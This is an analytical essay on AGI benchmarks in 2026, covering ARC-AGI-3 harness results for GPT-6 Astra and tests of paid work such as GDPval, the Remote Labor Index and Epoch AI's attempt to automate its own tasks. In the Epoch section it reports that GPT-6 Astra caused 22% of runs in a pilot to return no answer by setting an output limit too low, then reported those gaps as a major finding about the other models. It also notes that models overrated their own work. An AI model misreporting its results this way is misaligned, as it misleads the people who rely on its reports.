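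On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. The two tests differed only in the harness, the software that controls what the model sees, keeps and can do. The standard harness is the same for all companies' models. From one move to the next, it keeps only the notes that the model writes in its visible reply. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its models. It also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and it condenses the conversation when it gets long.

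| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the model's reasoning effort made little difference. When effort was set to none, there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may have come from keeping a fuller record of the game. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

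Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, not counting bonuses. It also calculated that the electricity a brain would use costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra learned the games from less experience than people did, but its thinking cost far more.

Many headlines set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of OpenAI's previous model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. On OpenAI's harness, where Astra scored 99.9%, OpenAI estimated that Sol would have scored about 30%, according to Hacker News user intenex. Either way, the improvement in one generation was very large.

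Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* shows these scores, without labelling the harness:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
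| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

The newest models still fall short on the standard harness. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Is memory an aid or part of the mind?

Whether Astra has matched people depends on which harness gives the right score. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company the same simple interface, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through it. TNW adds that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model, although any developer can use the same features.

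The people in San Francisco had no notepad, but they could remember why they had made each move. The standard harness roughly takes that memory away from a model after every move, so the model resembles the amnesic patient H.M. with a notebook. The Provider Adapter restores a kind of memory that every human player had. If someone with H.M.'s condition did badly at these games, we would blame his memory before we doubted his general intelligence. ARC Prize therefore expects something of a future AGI that it didn't require of the people it compares models with.

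One way to tell whether software gives a model hints or only memory is to check whether it contains information about the games. The Provider Adapter preserves what the model saw and thought, so it adds nothing to what Chollet would count as priors. A harness that people write after studying the games adds their knowledge of those games. ARC Prize found that Duke's harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The hints helped only where they happened to fit the game. The Provider Adapter worked on nearly every hidden game, so it can't consist mainly of hints.

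The human players had no tools for writing code, however, so ARC Prize treats results like those from the maze game as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Does training count as preparation?

ARC Prize can control what knowledge a task requires, but not what a test-taker already knows. The players in San Francisco had a lifetime of experience, and many had presumably played video games. Astra's training gave it far more knowledge to draw on than any of them had. Any of that knowledge that helps with a game counts as a prior and should lower Astra's score for learning efficiency.

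As with children learning words, the result depends on when we start counting the training, and ARC-AGI-3 starts at the first move of a game. That is the right way to test whether a trained machine can learn something new, but it doesn't show that the machine was trained efficiently.

A more specific worry is that companies train their models for the test itself. ARC Prize suspects this happened with its ARC-AGI puzzles. When its staff tested Google's Gemini 3, they gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code ARC-AGI uses. Chollet and colleagues infer that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, but they couldn't tell whether anyone had put it there on purpose or how much it had helped.

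Companies can also create practice material by having a model invent and solve puzzles like the public ones. They can then check the answers automatically, train on the successful reasoning and repeat the cycle millions of times. Chollet believes OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to do this for ARC-AGI-2, according to a *Fast Company* article copied into the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. He called it "preemptive brute forcing" because it means trying to guess every possible task in advance.

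A narrow system can also score well. Cognizant, an IT company, trained a small model only on ARC data, using a single graphics chip. Training the model and generating its answers took a little over four hours, and it solved about 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. That is close to o3's score on the hidden set, but the model can't do anything else. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and A. Gu, starts untrained on each puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1, which makes it an efficient learner in a very narrow domain.

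ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to prevent this by making the hidden games unlike the public ones. They write in their paper that official scores should go to systems that nobody has specially prepared, but ARC Prize can't inspect a company's training data. OpenAI says that its harness changes two settings and that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this doesn't tell us how Astra was trained. None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on imitation games, though nobody outside the company can rule it out.

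The results fit both explanations. Two models that scored around 80% on ARC-AGI-2 scored under 6% on ARC-AGI-3, as one would expect if they had practised on puzzles and not on games. But they are also weaker models, and a game takes many more steps than a puzzle.

At worst, a company might have trained its model on a million invented games. The model would then have learned to try each key, look for a goal and keep track of what changed, as many people have from video games. It would still have to work out the rules of each hidden game, and using fewer actions than people would still be evidence that it learned them quickly. But the practice would weaken the case for expecting it to learn as quickly on tasks that look nothing like turn-based games on a grid. The hidden games are new to Astra, but by September 2026 its developers had known for months what kind of test to expect.

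### Chollet's forecasts

In 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing money and attention towards large language models. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reprinted the remark in October 2026. His view that making models bigger wouldn't be enough has held up well, because the models that beat ARC-AGI-1 also reason about each problem. But those models were developed from language models, so their results on his own tests now count against the idea that the whole approach was a dead end.

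In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that an AI system's ability to reason, unlike a person's, still depended on how much it knew about the subject. The games tested that claim, since knowledge of a subject helps little when a designer has just invented the rules. Astra's results make the claim look weaker, unless its developers trained it on games of that kind.

His forecast of how long ARC-AGI-3 would last was closer. In February, before the launch, he gave it about a year but warned that scores would "go up fast" if large companies targeted it. It lasted six months. In a September post that a commenter quoted in the Hacker News discussion, he wrote that progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that its speed would surprise many people. He also said his 2021 forecast that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science was "looking obvious by the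 day" (Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*).

ARC Prize's more basic mistake was to expect, before the launch, that even successful machines would still take many more actions than people because they would have to explore much more. This remains true of methods that try everything. But the leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people. The gap in learning efficiency that the test was meant to measure was mostly a gap in whether the models understood the game at all.

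### A limit of the test or a moved goalpost

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and Mike Knoop, its other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This looked to intenex like resistance to the obvious. In intenex's view, a model and a suitable harness are together effectively AGI if they get a nearly perfect score on the best-known test of progress towards AGI after the test's makers have repeatedly made it harder.

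ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Chollet had given a different criterion in December 2024, writing that AGI would be here when it became "simply impossible" to create tasks that ordinary people find easy and AI finds hard. Under that criterion, beating one test only means that someone has to try to write another. Because he announced this in advance, replacing a beaten test with a new one can't fairly be called moving the goalposts.

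Still, ARC Prize encouraged the reading it now rejects. It calls ARC-AGI the only benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence, and it launched the games by contrasting scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for AI. Anyone who took that gap as the distance to AGI could reasonably conclude that closing it would mean reaching AGI.

There are good reasons not to draw that conclusion. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world has neither. The games' scope, in the terms of Chollet's definition, is narrow, whereas the ARC Prize definition of AGI covers any skill a person can acquire. The games are also short, with half of the human attempts lasting under eight minutes, so a high score shows learning over minutes but is little evidence of the ability to learn a trade over months. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that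 Astra is an advance and is pleased that it builds explicit models of its games, as he has long argued AI should. He thinks the key question is how robust that ability is, and expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

A weakness of Chollet's criterion is that it depends on how hard people look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. Under this criterion, one such task is enough to deny that AGI has arrived, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody has thought of it yet. How long each test stays hard for machines is still informative. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for little more than a year, and ARC-AGI-3 for six months. If the next test that ordinary people find easy stays hard for machines for only a few weeks, it will be difficult to maintain that machines learn much less efficiently than people.

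The next test may be of a different kind. ARC Prize is exploring how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation", meaning AI that improves itself and makes discoveries nobody specified. Ordinary people don't find these easy, and most never do either. Such a test could be useful, but a machine that failed it might still learn everything an ordinary person can, and just as fast. To deny that this machine was AGI, ARC Prize would have to take "human" in its definition to mean an exceptional human, which would raise the standard after it had been set.

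## Tests of paid work

A test of paid work can ignore how a machine got its skills, so it doesn't have to control for prior knowledge. The difficulty is finding a fair sample of tasks, since nobody can test a machine on every task in an economy. Researchers choose occupations, collect typical tasks from people who do those jobs, give the tasks to a model, and have experts compare its output with a professional's.

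To get from there to the "most" in OpenAI's Charter, one could weight each occupation by its wages. If occupation *j* earns a share *w*<sub>j</sub> of all wages, and the machine does at least as well as a professional on a share *s*<sub>j</sub> of its tasks, the machine's coverage is

$$C = \sum_j w_j s_j$$

Suppose nurses earn 60% of a town's wages and accountants earn 40%. A machine that matches the accountants on 90% of their tasks and the nurses on 10% scores 42% when the two occupations are weighted by wages (0.36 + 0.06). An unweighted average would give 50%.

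### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a set of tasks named after gross domestic product (GDP). The tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The designers chose only occupations with a lot of digital work, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a client from a price spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

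According to the research group Epoch AI, an expert in the field then sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a person, and ranks the two. Each of the 44 occupations has 30 tasks, so a plain average gives them equal weight, regardless of what they earn.

By February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%. If GDPval measured the Charter's definition directly, that model would have met it more than six months before Greg Brockman said OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI has since written a second version of GDPval for internal use, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra did. That gain only compares the two models, so it can't show how close either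 one comes to a professional.

AI agents scored much lower on the Remote Labor Index in the same month. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built it from 240 projects that freelancers had already done for clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. The freelancers reported spending 29 hours on the average project, and clients paid about $600. Most of the work is visual or audio, such as a 3D model and five animations for a set of earbuds. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where it is. The best rate was 2.5% at the launch in October 2025 and 4% in February 2026, when the best score on GDPval was 74%.

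Both tests use paid digital work, so much of the difference must come from the sample. Brand and Burnham point to the longer projects and to models' weakness with images and sound. Length now looks like a poor explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success rates were no lower on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

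The same update, from July 2026, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Better test conditions account for part of the rise. The first runs had a one-hour limit and little suitable software, while the new harness allowed 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticized the first one's work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Stronger models have come out since, so the top score is probably higher now.

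One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that held the stone were crudely rounded. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to see the flaw. The Center also built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. Human experts are expensive, which limits the size and frequency of such tests.

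### Workflows and computer use

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it published results on several other work tests. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a multi-step business process. Two months later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

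Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote Agents' Last Exam to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs by 2027. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported in July that agents completed about one task in four. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% in September, but much of that increase probably comes from OpenAI's use of a measure that gives partial credit. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 53.6% in the same comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5%, 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points above Fable 5.2.

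On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for Sol. According to OpenAI's launch page, this score includes partial credit and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at 89.3%, but on version 2.1, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

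Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) present a harder test in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their 206 tasks come from 11 fields where they expect those models to matter most, such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 follows with 16.4%, although safety filters that block some requests in biology and cybersecurity lower both scores. GDPx is useful for ranking the strongest models, but it is a poor sample of "most economically valuable work" because it deliberately omits industries such as government and real estate.

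### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho gave the best agents of the time three of the organisation's tasks, and they failed all three (Ho, *How close is AI to taking my job?*). By October his colleagues had expanded the test to six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders applied the requirements Epoch sets for its employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

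Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data center. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

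A score of 65% doesn't mean a model has done 65% of the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in the October round, it set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about those models. A reader who accepted the report would have been worse off than with no report.

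Epoch is a small research organisation and its staff set the standard, so these results can't represent paid work in general. No model passed any task, but Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If they had kept it, at least one model would probably have passed a task.

### What the tests leave out

In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, someone has already identified the task, collected the files and written clear instructions. The model replies once, and nobody asks it for changes. Brand and Burnham call such tasks too self-contained to show that a model could take over a profession. They expect models that score highly to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more time on planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

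Some tests include more of the clutter of real work. APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, surrounds the relevant files with half-finished work for other clients. Its top score in February 2026 was 30%. AA-Briefcase simulates projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of chat messages, emails and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5, the best model in June, met every requirement on 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed whole files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details found only by combining several sources, which makes their mistakes harder to spot.

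Even these projects end when the model hands in its work. An employee who stays for a year has to deal with the results of last month's decisions and notice when a routine has stopped making sense. The AI that ran a shop in San Francisco had to do that kind of work and fell behind on the rent.

All of these tests also leave out physical work, although half the jobs in Nilsson's sample require a body. In the conference version of the GDPval paper, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) call its contents "knowledge-work tasks", a narrower description than in the first version. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick counts a system as AGI if it equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He grants that this leaves out most actual jobs, in which the computer is only one part. By that standard he calls Fable 5.2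 "almost" AGI.

### Ability and adoption

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that anyone could see AGI arrive by watching the economy. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a technology affects the economy only once people adopt it, which took decades for electricity, computers and the internet. Companies have to develop usable products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to settle the rules. In the meantime people move to tasks that machines don't yet do. So a company could build a machine that meets the Charter's definition, and a year later the economic statistics might look much as before. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that AGI is not a milestone, that declaring it would change nothing for businesses or governments, and that people could recognise it only in retrospect.

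If they are right about the pace, a small share of automated work is weak evidence against AGI, since the Charter defines AGI by what systems can do. But they implicitly change that definition in the last step of their argument, because recognising AGI only after it has transformed the economy means judging it by its effects instead of its abilities.

Hong and colleagues suggest instead that the effects are small because the models' work isn't good enough. Suppose an analyst takes five hours to write a report, and a model's draft meets 65% of the requirements. She may need three hours to find and fix the faults, so she saves two hours and keeps her job. If the drafts were reliably complete, she could stop checking them, and the company might no longer need her for reports. On this account, the economic effect stays modest until quality gets close to 100% and then rises sharply.

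The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of what failure costs. Fable 5 was allowed to spend up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount each time and succeeded on 15.8% of projects, a client would pay about $950 for each usable result, compared with the average freelancer's fee of $600. The client would also have to work out which results were usable. The actual cost is lower when the model spends less than its limit. Still, a client could sensibly refuse to switch from freelancers to the model, and no reorganisation would help until the model got better or cheaper.

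Epoch's chart-making task supports Hong and colleagues, because Epoch partly automated that step within months, rather than decades, of a model being able to make an acceptable chart. But Epoch studies AI, and a hospital or a tax office would probably move more slowly. Both explanations can be right, for different tasks. Ability is the limit on tasks that models still fail, including most freelance projects. For tasks that models already do well, the time ordinary employers take to start using them would show how much adoption matters.

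### Saturated games and unfinished work

The models that have all but saturated ARC-AGI-3 do much worse on most tests of work:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, highest score | 99.9% | 100% | 97.7% |
| Epoch's own tasks | 65% | 65% | 82% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | about 64.5% | about 59% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | – | 51.4% |
| GDPx | – | 19.3% | 16.4% |

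These percentages use different scales. On ARC-AGI-3, 100% is roughly the level of the median person who finished, and on Epoch's tasks it is the standard for an employee. OpenAI's launch table gives no human score for AutomationBench or Agents' Last Exam, so a model that scores 50% on either may be far behind a professional or not behind at all.

One explanation for the gap is that a client's brief lacks the fixed rules and definite goals of ARC Prize's games. Epoch's results fit this explanation, since the models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgment. Mowshowitz similarly says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

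Writing about OpenAI's o3 in 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that such a system can't acquire new skills from experience unless its makers retrain it. OpenAI now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier work on a long project, which helps it remember facts, but remembering facts is different from improving with practice. Epoch AI tests for improvement with a board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, in which a model plays eight practice rounds before two that count. Early models didn't get better with practice. Starting with Astra, the leading models have scored above the median person on average, though they may be playing better from the start rather than learning from practice.

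The models' lack of memory can't explain much of the gap, however, because most of these tests involve only a single piece of work. Memory would matter more over months in a job, which the tests don't cover, so the scores may overstate how well the models would do in one.

Tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job and find hard to put into words, is a better candidate. Each freelancer behind the Remote Labor Index had worked at least 2,000 hours on Upwork, and a jeweller can recognise a well-made prong without consulting a rule. Models learn mostly from what people have written down or published, which contains less of this knowledge.

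Epoch tried to supply some of that knowledge through examples. Its staff gave Fable 5.1 many samples of their house style and asked for a graphic, but the model included so much information that the result was hard to read, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. The failure suggests a weakness in learning as well as in work, because the model had to infer an unstated rule from examples, as in an ARC puzzle. The gap may therefore lie partly between learning in grid games and learning elsewhere, which would be a problem with ARC-AGI-3's narrow scope. A weakness with images could also explain the cluttered graphic.

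The choice of tests exaggerates the gap too. GDPval, the work test with the broadest range of occupations, was close to saturated in February. APEX-Agents includes tasks revised to make them harder for models, Kan and colleagues advertise the difficulty of GDPx, and Epoch dropped the task that a model could do. ARC Prize has also replaced its tests as models beat them, but it has no successor to ARC-AGI-3 yet. The table therefore compares a learning test that models have already beaten with work tests that remain in use partly because models haven't beaten them. If ARC Prize publishes a new test that today's models fail, some of the gap will close without any change in the models.
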